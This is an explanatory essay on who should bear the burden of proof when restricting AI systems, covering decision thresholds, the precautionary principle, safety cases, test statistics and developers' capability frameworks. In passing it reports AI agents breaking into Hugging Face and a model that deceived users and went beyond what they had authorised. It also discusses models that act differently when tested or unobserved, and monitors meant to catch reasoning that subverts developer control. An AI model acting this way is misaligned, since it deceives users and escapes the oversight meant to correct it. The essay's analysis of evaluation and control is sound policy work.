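# Burden of proof in restricting AI capabilities and user access

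## What a burden of proof decides, and when the default matters

The burden of proof determines which party loses when the evidence does not settle a question. If the prosecutor in a criminal trial cannot prove guilt, the defendant goes free, even if he committed the crime. The same kind of rule, often unwritten, applies when a government or a company wants to restrict what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do or who may use it. Either the party that wants the restriction must show danger, or the party that wants access must show that access is safe enough.

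The same test results can lead to opposite decisions depending on who carries the burden of proof. Suppose a model is good at finding software flaws, which defenders could repair and attackers could exploit. In a month of testing, it completes some steps of an attack and fails at others, and the testers estimate a 40% chance that it would give an attacker substantial help. Suppose too that whoever carries the burden must make the case with 75% confidence. Under *default-allow*, the model stays available until someone shows enough danger. The government can show only a 40% chance of substantial help to an attacker, so the developer keeps selling the model. Under *default-deny*, the model stays restricted until someone shows that access is safe enough. The developer can show only a 60% chance that it wouldn't give such help, so customers don't get it.

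The conflict disappears if the required confidence drops to "more likely than not". A 40% chance that the model is dangerous is still too low for the government to prove its case, but a 60% chance that it is safe is now enough for the developer, so the model goes on sale under either default. The default therefore matters only within a range of estimates, which widens as the rule demands more proof. At a required confidence of 75%, the default decides every case in which the estimated probability of danger is between 25% and 75%. At 95%, it decides every case between 5% and 95%, which may include nearly all cases involving a new technology.

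### The legal terms

Lawyers divide the burden of proof into two duties. The *burden of production* is the duty to present evidence, and a party that presents none loses before the decision-maker weighs the case. The *burden of persuasion* is the duty to convince the decision-maker. The burden of production can pass back and forth during a case, but the burden of persuasion normally stays with one party. For example, if the government presents a worrying test result, the developer must answer it, but the government may still have to prove danger. A legislature can therefore require a developer to hand over its test results without making it prove that its system is safe.

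The *standard of proof* is how convincing the evidence must be. American civil courts generally ask whether a claim is more likely true than not, and criminal courts demand proof beyond a reasonable doubt. The standard between these is "clear and convincing" evidence, which some lawyers loosely equate with a 75% probability (Kaplow, "Burden of Proof," *Yale Law Journal*, 2012).

A *rebuttable presumption* is a conclusion that the decision-maker treats as true until the other party disproves it. It lets one party prove an easy fact in place of a hard one. A law might presume, for instance, that any model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power is dangerous. The regulator then has to prove only how much computing power the developer used, and the developer has to prove that the model is not dangerous. European lawmakers have used this technique for AI.

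### How sure one has to be before restricting

None of these terms determines where the standard should lie. A simple calculation does, if one has the numbers for it. Let *p* be the probability that the system is dangerous, *H* the loss from allowing a dangerous system, and *B* the loss from restricting a safe one. Allowing the system carries an expected loss of *p* × *H*. Restricting it carries an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × *B*. Restriction is the better choice when the loss from allowing is larger, that is, when *pH* > (1 − *p*)*B*, which rearranges to

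*p* > *B* / (*B* + *H*).

If wrongly allowing the system would be 99 times as bad as wrongly restricting it (*H* = 99*B*), the threshold is 1/100, so restriction is the better choice once the chance of danger exceeds 1%. If the two mistakes are equally bad (*H* = *B*), the threshold is 50%. The software model's 40% chance of danger is far above the first threshold but below the second, so the model would be restricted only under the first assumption.

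The formula can also be used to work out what a burden of proof assumes about the two errors. Requiring the government to show danger with 75% confidence makes sense if wrongful restriction is three times as bad as wrongful release. Requiring the developer to show safety with 75% confidence sets the threshold at a 25% chance of danger, which makes sense only if wrongful release is three times as bad as wrongful restriction. People who argue about who should carry the burden are largely arguing about *H* and *B*, whether or not they mention them.

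The threshold depends only on the ratio of *H* to *B*, so enormous stakes do not by themselves favour restriction. Kaplow makes this point against the usual defence of the criminal standard. High stakes make wrongful convictions worse, but they also make wrongful acquittals worse, and scaling both by the same factor leaves the threshold unchanged. A dangerous system usually has good uses too, and a ban removes those along with the harm, so *H* is the harm minus the lost benefits. If the benefits are *B* whether or not the system is dangerous, and the gross harm is *D*, then *H* = *D* − *B* and the threshold simplifies to *B*/*D*. Harm a hundred times as large as the benefits again gives a threshold of 1%.

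The formula follows from Kaplow's account of licensing, where an authority decides whether to permit future conduct, as it does with drivers, drugs and mergers. He considers what happens when the authority slightly lowers the amount of evidence it needs for a prohibition. It stops some additional harmful applicants, and society gains the harm avoided minus those applicants' private benefits. It also stops some additional harmless applicants, and society loses their benefits. The authority should keep lowering the requirement until the gain and the loss from a further small reduction are equal. On this view, the 50% standard is right only when the two errors happen to be equally harmful, and Kaplow suspects that much of its appeal comes from being an obvious round number. An examiner, for example, should want more certainty about a driver's safety before issuing a licence for trucks that carry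 hazardous substances than before issuing an ordinary one.

The main difficulty, as Kaplow concedes, is that the quantities are hard to determine, and for AI this difficulty is severe. Two officials who agree that the danger is 40% can still disagree about restriction because one thinks *H* is a hundred times *B* and the other thinks they are about equal, and no test of the model will settle the disagreement. Kaplow's licensing model also assumes that the authority can enforce a prohibition perfectly and at no cost. If people denied one model simply move to another that is just as capable, a restriction gains much less than *H*. Officials also do not always want what is good for society. Kaplow notes that a demanding standard of proof can be worth having, even if it allows some harm, where a government might otherwise use its powers against political opponents.

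Kaplow calls the default "immaterial" in his licensing analysis, and under his assumptions he is right. The tribunal always has some estimate of the danger to compare with the threshold, so the default decides only exact ties. With the threshold at 1%, "the government must show more than a 1% chance of danger" and "the developer must show at least a 99% chance of safety" are the same rule. Defaults matter in practice because rules often set the standard without regard to *H* and *B*, which opens the gap described above, and because there is often no estimate to compare with the threshold, either because nobody ran the tests or because the party that ran them did not share the results.

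### Harm that lasts, and benefits that never arrive

Irreversibility raises *H* because the loss is permanent and because the decision-maker loses the chance to correct the mistake after learning more. A restriction usually preserves that chance, because officials can lift it later. *B* is also small for a short restriction. Suppose *B* for a one-month pause is a twelfth of *B* for a year's ban, and *H* is 99 times the yearly *B*. The threshold for the pause is then about 0.08%, less than a tenth of the threshold for the ban.

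That calculation makes pauses look better than they are, because it assumes that a month's delay prevents the harm. It does so only if someone uses the month to find out whether the model is dangerous and acts on the answer. If nobody learns anything, the delay just postpones the harm, and the officials face the same 40% at the end of the month. A series of pauses, each with a small downside, can also add up to a ban without anyone having justified one.

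Forgone benefits have the opposite effect because they raise *B*. Econlib (2007) makes the economist's argument that progress people never see because someone blocked a change is as much a loss as the losses they do see. Some forgone benefits are also irreversible. If attackers break into a hospital through a flaw that a restricted model would have found, lifting the restriction later does not restore the patients' privacy. And since nobody can identify the particular hospital that the model would have saved, an official who fears blame has reason to understate *B*.

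### Precaution and its opposite

Two well-known principles are meant to assign the burden of proof before anyone estimates *H* and *B*. One is the *precautionary principle*, which comes from environmental policy and has weak and strong versions. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This is a weak version, because it doesn't change who bears the burden of proof.

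The strong version of the precautionary principle shifts the burden of proof. In January 1998, a group of scientists, lawyers, officials and environmentalists agreed on such a version at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. The Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle* calls for precautionary measures when an activity threatens health or the environment, even if scientists have not fully established cause and effect. It adds that the proponent of the activity, "rather than the public, should bear the burden of proof".

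Their text sets no standard of proof, and a burden of proof decides little without one. A developer who must show that a model is more likely than not to be safe can release it on the evidence already given, but could not release anything if required to prove that no harm will ever follow.

The more famous objection is that the strong principle is self-defeating. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argues that it leads "in no direction at all", because in the relevant cases every step, including doing nothing, creates some risk. Withholding the software model from defenders also threatens harm, because it leaves flaws unrepaired. An official who proposes the restriction is therefore proposing a risky activity and would have to prove it safe. Since the official cannot do that either, the principle forbids both releasing the model and restricting it.

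Sunstein's objection seems correct against a literal reading of the precautionary principle. The Wingspread Statement partly answers it by requiring an examination of the full range of alternatives, including no action. But anyone who compares alternatives has to ask how likely and how large each harm is, and is then doing the calculation with *p*, *H* and *B*. This leaves the principle as a rule for cases in which the calculation cannot be done. That rule is more modest than what the principle's supporters wanted, but it is still useful, and Sunstein's objection does not apply to it.

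The transhumanist philosopher Max More wrote the *proactionary principle* in the mid-2000s as a reply to the precautionary principle. Extropy Institute's *The Proactionary Principle* argues that because the freedom to innovate is valuable to humanity, those who propose restrictions carry the burden of proof and must also count the opportunities that would be lost.

More's rule has the same weakness as the Wingspread rule, except that it errs toward allowing models. Suppose *H* = 99*B* and the probability of danger is 40%. Allowing the model then carries an expected loss of 39.6*B* and restricting it one of 0.6*B*, yet a government that has to prove danger with 75% confidence can't restrict it. More would probably reply that his rule also calls for measures in proportion to the probability and size of the impacts. But applying that clause requires the same expected-loss calculation, as does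 applying the Wingspread clause on alternatives.

Holbrook and Briggle (2013) argue in *Knowing and acting* that how much knowledge people want before acting tends to depend on what they stand to gain or lose. A company that acts early collects the gains without bearing the full harm of its pollution, while the people who drink the water would rather wait. *H* and *B* therefore fall on different people, but the formula adds them up as if one person bore both. A party that carries neither the burden of proof nor most of the harm also has little reason to look for evidence of danger.

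### Who has the evidence

A separate argument, which doesn't depend on the size of the losses, places the burden on whoever has access to the facts. Its best-known statement is in Judge Christopher Weeramantry's dissent from a decision on nuclear testing (International Court of Justice, 1995). New Zealand had sued France in 1973 over tests in the South Pacific, and the case ended in 1974 because France had undertaken to stop testing in the atmosphere. In 1995, when France was testing underground at the atolls of Mururoa and Fangataufa, New Zealand asked the court to reopen the case, and the court refused.

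New Zealand could not prove what was happening inside the atolls. It said France had not released the locations of the test shafts and had allowed only three limited scientific investigations at Mururoa and none at Fangataufa, where the larger explosions had taken place. Weeramantry reasoned that a claimant in this position has difficulty proving its case because the party threatening the damage holds most of the necessary information. He set out two ways to proceed. The Court could leave the burden on New Zealand and ask whether it had made out a *prima facie* case, meaning enough evidence to support the claim if nobody answers it. Or it could put the burden on France and treat the danger as *prima facie* established unless France proved the tests safe.

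He wrote that international law supported the reversed burden well enough for the Court to act on it, but he did not use it himself. He found that New Zealand had made out its case under the ordinary burden. The passage people cite for reversing the burden comes from a dissent that did not depend on it.

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, apply the argument to AI. They write that it is logical to transfer the burden to AI developers, who should fully understand the threat that their products pose before putting them on the market. They acknowledge that reversing the burden has not yet received enough international support, and that in 2010, in a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills, the International Court of Justice held that a precautionary approach does not by itself reverse the burden of proof.

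Their argument depends heavily on the word "should". France knew where its shafts were, but a developer that has the model, the test results and the staff who ran the tests may not understand the threat any better than a capable outsider with the same access would. Possession of the evidence is a good reason to impose a burden of production, because the holder can produce it more easily than anyone else and is sometimes the only one who can. It is a weaker reason to impose the burden of persuasion. Once the evidence is produced, both sides can see it, and who ought to lose if it is still inconclusive depends on *H* and *B* again. Weeramantry's own example fits this reading. He pointed out that France had the power to carry out an environmental impact assessment, and that if it confirmed that the tests were safe, New Zealand's claim would fail.

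### What silence proves

Perhaps nobody needs to compel the party with the evidence to disclose it, if its silence is informative enough. The economists Sanford Grossman (1981) and Paul Milgrom (1981) reached this result independently, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and *Good News and Bad News* respectively. They wrote about sellers and buyers, but the reasoning also applies to a developer and a regulator.

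Suppose every developer has tested its model and knows its danger score, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Developers can withhold the score but cannot forge it, and publishing costs nothing. If all of them stay silent, the regulator assumes the average, 50. Every developer with a score below 50 then does better by publishing. Once they have, the regulator knows that the unpublished scores are between 50 and 100 and assumes 75, so developers with scores between 50 and 75 publish as well. The assumed score rises to 87.5, and so on, until only the worst model's score remains hidden. The regulator can therefore assume that a silent developer has the worst score, and it gets the evidence without requiring anyone to produce it.

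Ronald Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, showed that this breaks down when the regulator cannot be sure that a silent developer has something to hide. If half of all developers never ran the test and cannot prove it, then 50 of every 100 are silent because they know nothing, and their average score is 50. In equilibrium, every tested developer with a score above about 59 also stays silent. There are about 21 of these, with an average score of 79. The average across all 71 silent developers is 59, so the regulator treats a developer that knows its model scores 95 as if it scored 59. If only one developer in ten is untested, the cut-off rises to about 76, which makes bad results harder to hide, but a developer with a score of 95 still gains by staying silent.

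The second situation is more realistic for AI. Tests for dangerous abilities are expensive, there is no settled list of them, and outsiders often cannot tell whether a developer ran a given test. A duty to run specified tests solves much of this problem, because a developer that reports no result can no longer offer the innocent explanation that it never ran the test. The duty also changes incentives beforehand, since a developer that suspects a bad result is better off not testing when ignorance is a good excuse.

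### Four kinds of opacity

The argument from possession of the evidence and the argument from silence both work only if somebody can see the facts, and sometimes nobody can. It also matters who cannot see them. *Opacity*, a party's inability to see the facts that would settle the question, comes in four kinds in disputes over AI, and they need different remedies.

Nobody, including the developer, can reliably determine a model's abilities from its weights. Testers have to try things, and while a success proves that an ability exists, a failure may mean only that they did not find the right way to prompt the model. A duty to produce evidence can yield only the evidence that exists, and a party's failure to produce any no longer suggests that it is hiding something. When evidence is this limited, whoever bears the burden of persuasion under a demanding standard will lose, so the choice of default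 nearly decides the outcome.

A developer can hold facts about its system that outsiders lack, as France did in its dispute with New Zealand. The argument for placing the burden on whoever holds the evidence is strongest in this situation, and a duty to test and disclose does the most good. Proposals for a safety case, a structured argument by the developer that a system is safe enough for a stated use, are mainly meant to address this gap in information.

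Officials may impose a restriction based on intelligence they refuse to reveal, or give no reasons at all. The argument that whoever holds the evidence should produce it then applies to the government, which ought to show its evidence at least to a judge who can examine it in private. Otherwise the developer cannot in practice rebut a presumption of danger, because it does not know what it has to rebut. The officials' silence is hard to interpret for a reason close to Dye's: they may be protecting a good source, or they may have no evidence.

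Finally, the company that provides a model sees a user's request but not the purpose behind it, and a security researcher and a thief may type the same words. The user knows the purpose but has trouble proving it, since an identity document shows who someone is but is little evidence of what they will do. Base rates make this worse. Suppose one user in a thousand is an attacker, and attackers send a certain kind of request 50 times as often as other users do. The chance that any one such request comes from an attacker is still only about 5%. A provider that believes *H* = 99*B* should still block these requests, even though it will refuse about 20 from people who meant no harm for every one it stops from an attacker.

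## Proposals that developers prove safety before release

By 2023, some AI companies were letting outside testers examine their largest models before release. The best known was ARC Evals, a small team that later became the research organisation METR. Some people in the field thought a company should be free to release a model unless these testers found something wrong with it. That year, a writer on an AI safety forum objected that this left the burden of proof with a handful of testers. The writer wanted the company to present evidence that its model was safe, and a government or government-approved body to judge that evidence.

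Andrea Miotti's *Taking control*, written for the UK's AI Safety Summit of November 2023, turned the idea into a scheme based on computing power. Companies could train models freely below a "danger threshold". Above it, they would have to convince a regulator that the risk of human extinction was acceptably low before building or releasing a model. Above a still higher limit, only an international consortium could train models. Miotti suggested 10<sup>24</sup> operations for that limit, roughly the size of ChatGPT at the time. The leading models of 2026 are far above it, so a company could not train them under his scheme, even with strong evidence that they were safe.

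Miotti called this kind of evidence "affirmative safety". *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) expressed the standard of proof in numbers. A regulator would list the kinds of catastrophe it cares about and set a maximum acceptable probability for each, and the developer would have to show that its activities keep each risk below its limit. The paper's illustrative limits include 1 in 100,000 for AI-enabled cyberattacks that create a major national security risk and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock from automation.

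These limits lack a unit. If 1 in 100,000 means per model per year, then 50 such models could carry a combined risk of 1 in 2,000 every year. The nuclear rules that Wasil and colleagues use as a template are more specific, requiring evidence that a reactor design would suffer core damage less than once in 10,000 years. Even nuclear limits are easy to misquote. Miotti treats 0.1% as the permitted chance that a reactor raises cancer risk nearby, but Wasil and colleagues explain that the figure for reactor accidents is a fraction of certain other risks people already face, which is a much stricter limit.

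### The four parts of a safety case

Engineers in other dangerous industries already use safety cases for this kind of proof, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope.

A developer might want to show that its model cannot materially help anyone carry out a cyberattack. "Materially" is too vague to test, so the objective must quantify the model's *uplift*, the improvement over what people could do without it. The objective might be that access to the model raises the share of moderately skilled attackers who can break into a typical company network by no more than two percentage points. The developer might argue that such attackers usually get stuck on writing code to exploit a flaw, and that the model can't write such code either. Its evidence might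 be the model's failures on exploit-writing tasks and a trial in which 100 people attempt a practice intrusion with the model and 100 without it. The scope specifies the version of the model, its tools, how people reach it and which attackers the case covers. This case doesn't show whether the model would help a foreign intelligence service, and it no longer holds if the developer gives the model new tools.

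Now suppose that 10 people succeed in each group. The model seems to have made no difference, but with groups this small, a real uplift of up to about seven points could have gone unnoticed (at 95% confidence). The developer has missed its objective, and would need about 1,200 people in each group to bring the margin down to two points. It could rely on the argument about exploit code instead, but a reviewer might reply that attackers can buy the exploit from someone else and use the model for everything after that. This weakness would not have been visible in a list of test scores, because the list wouldn't have included the reasons the scores were supposed to matter.

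The arguments a developer can make also change as models improve. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli, Krueger and Larsen, 2024) sorts these arguments into four types. A developer can argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would contain it, that it would behave well even though it could do harm, or, for much more powerful systems, that a trustworthy AI adviser vouches for it. Inability is the easiest to test, but it is the first argument to fail as models become more capable. In August 2026 OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its Astra model might reach the company's "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The developer of such a model can hardly argue that it would be no use to an attacker, so it has to argue that its safeguards would prevent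 an attack.

### Why safety is harder to prove than danger

One successful intrusion proves danger, and a short calculation shows how much less a clean test proves.

Let *r* be the probability that the model gives dangerous help on any one test. The chance that *n* independent tests all come out clean is (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To rule out a value of *r* with 95% confidence, the tester needs a clean run that would have had at most a 5% chance of happening at that value. Setting (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives, for small *r*,

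*r* ≈ 3/*n*.

If a model passes 300 tests without a failure, its failure rate is probably below about 1%. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure, or about 4.7 million if one fails. That many tests may be practical when each is a single question with a short answer, but not when each is an attempted intrusion lasting several hours. Even a rate of one in a million may be too high, since a model that receives ten million dangerous requests a year could still answer ten of them.

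The formula also assumes that the tests are independent. A thousand rewordings of one request are closer to one test than to a thousand. Graders also have to recognise failures, and if they miss half of the dangerous answers, the bound doubles to 6/*n*. The assumption that the tests resemble real use is the most likely to fail. Attackers look for inputs that work and share them, so the model can fail far more often for them than in any sample a tester would draw. The assumption also fails if the model behaves differently when it detects a test.

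Developers can show a very low failure rate with fewer tests by combining safeguards. Suppose the model wrongly complies with one dangerous request in 1,000, and a separate system that checks its answers misses one dangerous answer in 1,000. If the two fail independently, one dangerous request in a million gets through, and about 3,000 tests of each safeguard without a failure would support that claim, with somewhat less than 95% confidence that both rates hold. But the developer also has to show that the safeguards fail independently, because if one trick defeats both, the true rate could be one in 1,000.

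This is why Wasil and colleagues want evidence about the model's internal workings and how the developer trained it, as well as tests of behaviour. In one exercise they suggest, the developer is given a set of models that behave identically in the chosen situations, but some have been trained to disobey when nobody is watching. The developer must identify those models from their internals alone. A developer that could do this reliably would have evidence that behavioural tests cannot provide, however many the models pass. When Wasil and colleagues wrote, though, research on model internals had not produced findings that could meaningfully strengthen a safety case, and there were few mathematical guarantees for large models.

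### The objection that nobody can meet the burden

Critics on the forum replied in 2023 that a rule requiring proof of safety is a ban on AI development, since nobody knows what such a proof would look like. They expected officials who didn't want a ban to accept a substitute for that proof. A developer might file a six-thousand-page document that only large companies could afford to write, or prove something narrow and irrelevant, such as that the model never produces a racial slur.

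Miotti agrees with the rule's critics that AI experts "do not know how to show affirmative safety", and he finds this concerning. The two sides differ over what to do in the meantime. That depends on the relative size of two losses, *H* from allowing a dangerous system and *B* from restricting a safe one. Someone who thinks *H* is thousands of times *B* can support the rule even while accepting that it amounts to a temporary ban.

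One sympathetic commenter suggested speaking of a "burden of evidence" instead. The developer would report that it had spent a certain amount of effort trying to make the model misbehave and had found no problems. This request is sensible but weaker than it appears. If the developer may release the model once it has filed the report, it has only a burden of production, meaning that it must present evidence, but the evidence can be inconclusive. The proposal is default-deny only if a reviewer who finds the report unconvincing can refuse the release.

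Staged release is a better answer. The developer first makes a case for a small group of users, where *H* is lower because fewer people can do harm, and uses what it learns to support the next case. Staged release also replaces some artificial tests with real use. If 1,000 users make 300 requests each without incident, the 3/*n* formula gives an upper bound of one incident per 100,000 requests. However, that bound applies only to people like those 1,000 users, and companies tend to choose first users they trust. The developer therefore learns least from the early stages about what would happen if attackers had access.

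Another objection is that the burden falls only on developers who obey the rule. If a careful company spends a year on its safety case while a careless one keeps training, the rule may make things worse. Miotti would bind every developer through a treaty, a global limit on computing power and an international body to enforce it. This answers the objection, but it makes his proposal depend on an agreement among the major powers, which is much harder to get than a national law.

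### The comparison with medicines

Supporters of the rule often cite the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which makes a manufacturer show that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it. Critics cite the same agency as a warning, because a demanding regulator also keeps good drugs from patients, and that harm is harder to see. Britain authorised the first Covid-19 vaccine in December 2020, nine days before the FDA did. The FDA also approves some drugs it should reject, and many doctors thought it did so in 2021 when it approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab against the advice of its outside experts.

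One of the forum's readers preferred aviation as a model because the industry seemed competent and had a good reputation. Another replied that the FDA was the closer match, since the public rarely complains that planes are too safe. The two differ mostly in how people assign blame. Excessive caution in aviation makes tickets more expensive, but few passengers blame the regulator for that. When a drug regulator is too cautious, patients know which drug they wanted and couldn't get. An AI regulator would probably be in the FDA's position, because companies and users would know which model they were waiting for.

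Safety is also easier to test for a drug than for a general-purpose model. A manufacturer seeks approval for a particular dose and illness, so it can run a trial on people much like the eventual patients. A general-purpose model has no such list of uses, and some users may look for ways to turn it into a weapon, which most patients don't do with a drug. The FDA's record is therefore good evidence of how officials behave when they are blamed more for one kind of error than the other, but we can learn little from it about whether an AI developer could produce evidence as good as a drug trial.

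### Developers who write their own case

Whoever writes a safety case also chooses which evidence to include. Suppose a dangerous model has a 20% chance of passing any given set of tests, and the developer runs 20 sets. The chance that it passes at least one is about 99%, so a developer that reports only successes will almost always have one to report. Selective reporting need not be dishonest, since staff who have worked on a model for a year may sincerely believe that the tests it failed were badly designed.

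Stating the tests in advance and reporting all of them would prevent the simplest form of selective reporting. OpenAI proposed another remedy in its September 2026 guidelines for safety cases. According to Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI Issues AI Training Safety Guidelines* (2026, in Chinese), someone from another team looks for flaws in the case, estimates the risk independently, and presents both in a written dissent, to which the training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the training run.

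Giving each reviewer a veto raises the standard of proof even if no one sets a numerical threshold. Suppose each of three reviewers would stop a dangerous run 60% of the time and wrongly stop a safe one 10% of the time. If they judge independently, at least one of them stops 94% of dangerous runs and 27% of safe ones. But three executives at one company, reading the same document under the same commercial pressure, do not judge independently, so the real gain is smaller.

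### From release to training

OpenAI had earlier seemed unlikely to ask for this. In March 2025 its former head of policy research, Miles Brundage, criticised a new company post about safety because he thought it pushed OpenAI towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025).

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were still in development broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. A safety case written for release would have come too late. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deceptive behaviour, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of the finished model could not have caught a problem that arose much earlier. In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks on the models it meant to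 deploy. It also held back its largest planned run until it had more evidence of *alignment*, meaning that the model acts as its developers intend.

OpenAI's September guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, proposed making that emergency measure a general rule. Developers would need structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* noted that the guidelines did not cover deployment. By November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and that a model needed a safety review to move from research to internal use and from there to public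 release.

OpenAI's most practical version of default-deny is its rule for alarms. When monitoring suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, Help Net Security reported. Staff can meet this burden because the question is narrow and the records are at hand, and a mistaken pause does little harm.

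In September, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra after its tests found that the model deceived users more than its predecessor did and went beyond what users had authorised. This is weaker evidence that the burden has moved, because a company that releases every model unless someone shows it is dangerous could have made the same decision.

In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the guidelines but doubts that carrying out all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries that a developer working from a list of risks can address every item and still miss a danger nobody listed. He also quotes Sean Heelan, who thinks OpenAI's real default is that training must go on, with as few incidents as possible. Heelan would allow training only with a guarantee that it won't interfere with other people's systems, and if that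 guarantee is hard to give, he considers that the company's problem. Mowshowitz would tolerate some accidents if OpenAI could easily pay for the damage and did so. That seems right for damage of that size, because the company would then bear *H* as well as *B*, but it doesn't help with a catastrophe that no company could pay for.

### Evaluators inside the company

Every reviewer who can veto a run under the September guidelines works for OpenAI. The plan to involve outside evaluators came from its competitor Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a three-step framework for slowing AI development that month. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed the framework, according to The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with employee-level access,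 and on 12 September Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, as Mowshowitz recounts in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as evaluators. METR will examine alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months. They will assess whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers' control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. The last question matters most, because good results on the other three would be much less reassuring if monitors can't detect the reasoning.

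The evaluators have less access than an employee would. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that OpenAI in many cases approves the members of the evaluators' teams and chooses which staff they may speak to. It can also withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical infeasibility. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but these restrictions appear in the parties' own announcements. They again let the developer select the evidence, now before the evaluator arrives.

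Apollo did obtain one term that limits the damage, the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right an essential part of the agreement. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential details, but may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can use what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so. Readers can therefore learn that OpenAI withheld something, though not what, and are less likely to mistake its silence for an absence of evidence.

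Evaluators also need time to use whatever access they get. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit spent six days on site at OpenAI. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they rated significantly below human researchers in judgement and reliability. The three had 18 working days between them, while Apollo's team will have roughly 500.

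## Developers' thresholds: restricting a model because danger cannot be ruled out

Before OpenAI proposed safety cases for training, the large developers had written narrower rules for themselves. These rules are based on *capability thresholds*, levels of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or hold back a model. After a 2024 summit in Seoul, twelve companies published frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). Anthropic's framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework.

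### How a threshold works

The developer first names a dangerous ability, then tests the model for it. In Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the threshold for weapons is the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Testers can't ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they use substitutes, such as tasks about acquiring a virus and long sessions in which experts try to get dangerous help from the model.

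If staff then judge that the model has reached the threshold, the framework prescribes safeguards. For this threshold, Anthropic applies its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard, which covers misuse of the model and theft of its weights. Anthropic guards against misuse with classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests and answers and block a narrow range of information about biological weapons. It also has more than 100 security controls to guard against theft, including limits on how fast data can leave its systems, which would slow any attempt to copy the weights because they are a very large file.

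The burden of proof depends on what happens when tests are inconclusive. In May 2025, Anthropic explained that a model needed the stronger safeguards if it had reached the threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was "sufficiently far below" the threshold. Anthropic therefore had to rule out the danger before releasing a model with only the ordinary safeguards.

Suppose a model counts as dangerous if its true score on a set of tests is above 70, and measured scores can be off by up to 10 points. A company that restricts only models it has shown to be dangerous will restrict those that score above 80. A company that restricts models unless it can rule out danger will restrict those that score above 60. If the error grows to 20 points, these limits move to 90 and 50. Less accurate tests therefore lead to fewer restrictions under the first rule and more under the second,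 so only the second gives a developer that wants to avoid restrictions a reason to improve its tests.

### Restriction without proof of danger

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3. It had judged the previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to be far enough below the weapons threshold not to need ASL-3. Opus 4 did clearly better on some of the proxy tasks, and some outside testers reported that it performed differently in kind from any model they had tested. Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 needed ASL-3, but it "could not rule out the need for the ASL-3 Standard". It said it might remove the safeguards if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

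Anthropic called this decision proactive and said that its policy allowed it to err on the side of caution. But by its own account of the policy, the safeguards were required, because it had not established that Opus 4 was sufficiently far below the threshold. Opus 4 would have had the same safeguards under either description, but only the first would let Anthropic later release a model without them while still unsure whether it was far enough below the threshold.

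OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and use software on a person's behalf. It treated the system as "High" capability in biology and chemistry, a level it defines as able to meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. The *ChatGPT agent system card* concedes that "we do not have definitive evidence that this model could meaningfully help a novice" do this, and OpenAI later used almost the same wording for GPT-5. An OpenAI researcher quoted by Fortune (2025) said it would still have been "deeply irresponsible" to release ChatGPT agent without comprehensive safeguards.

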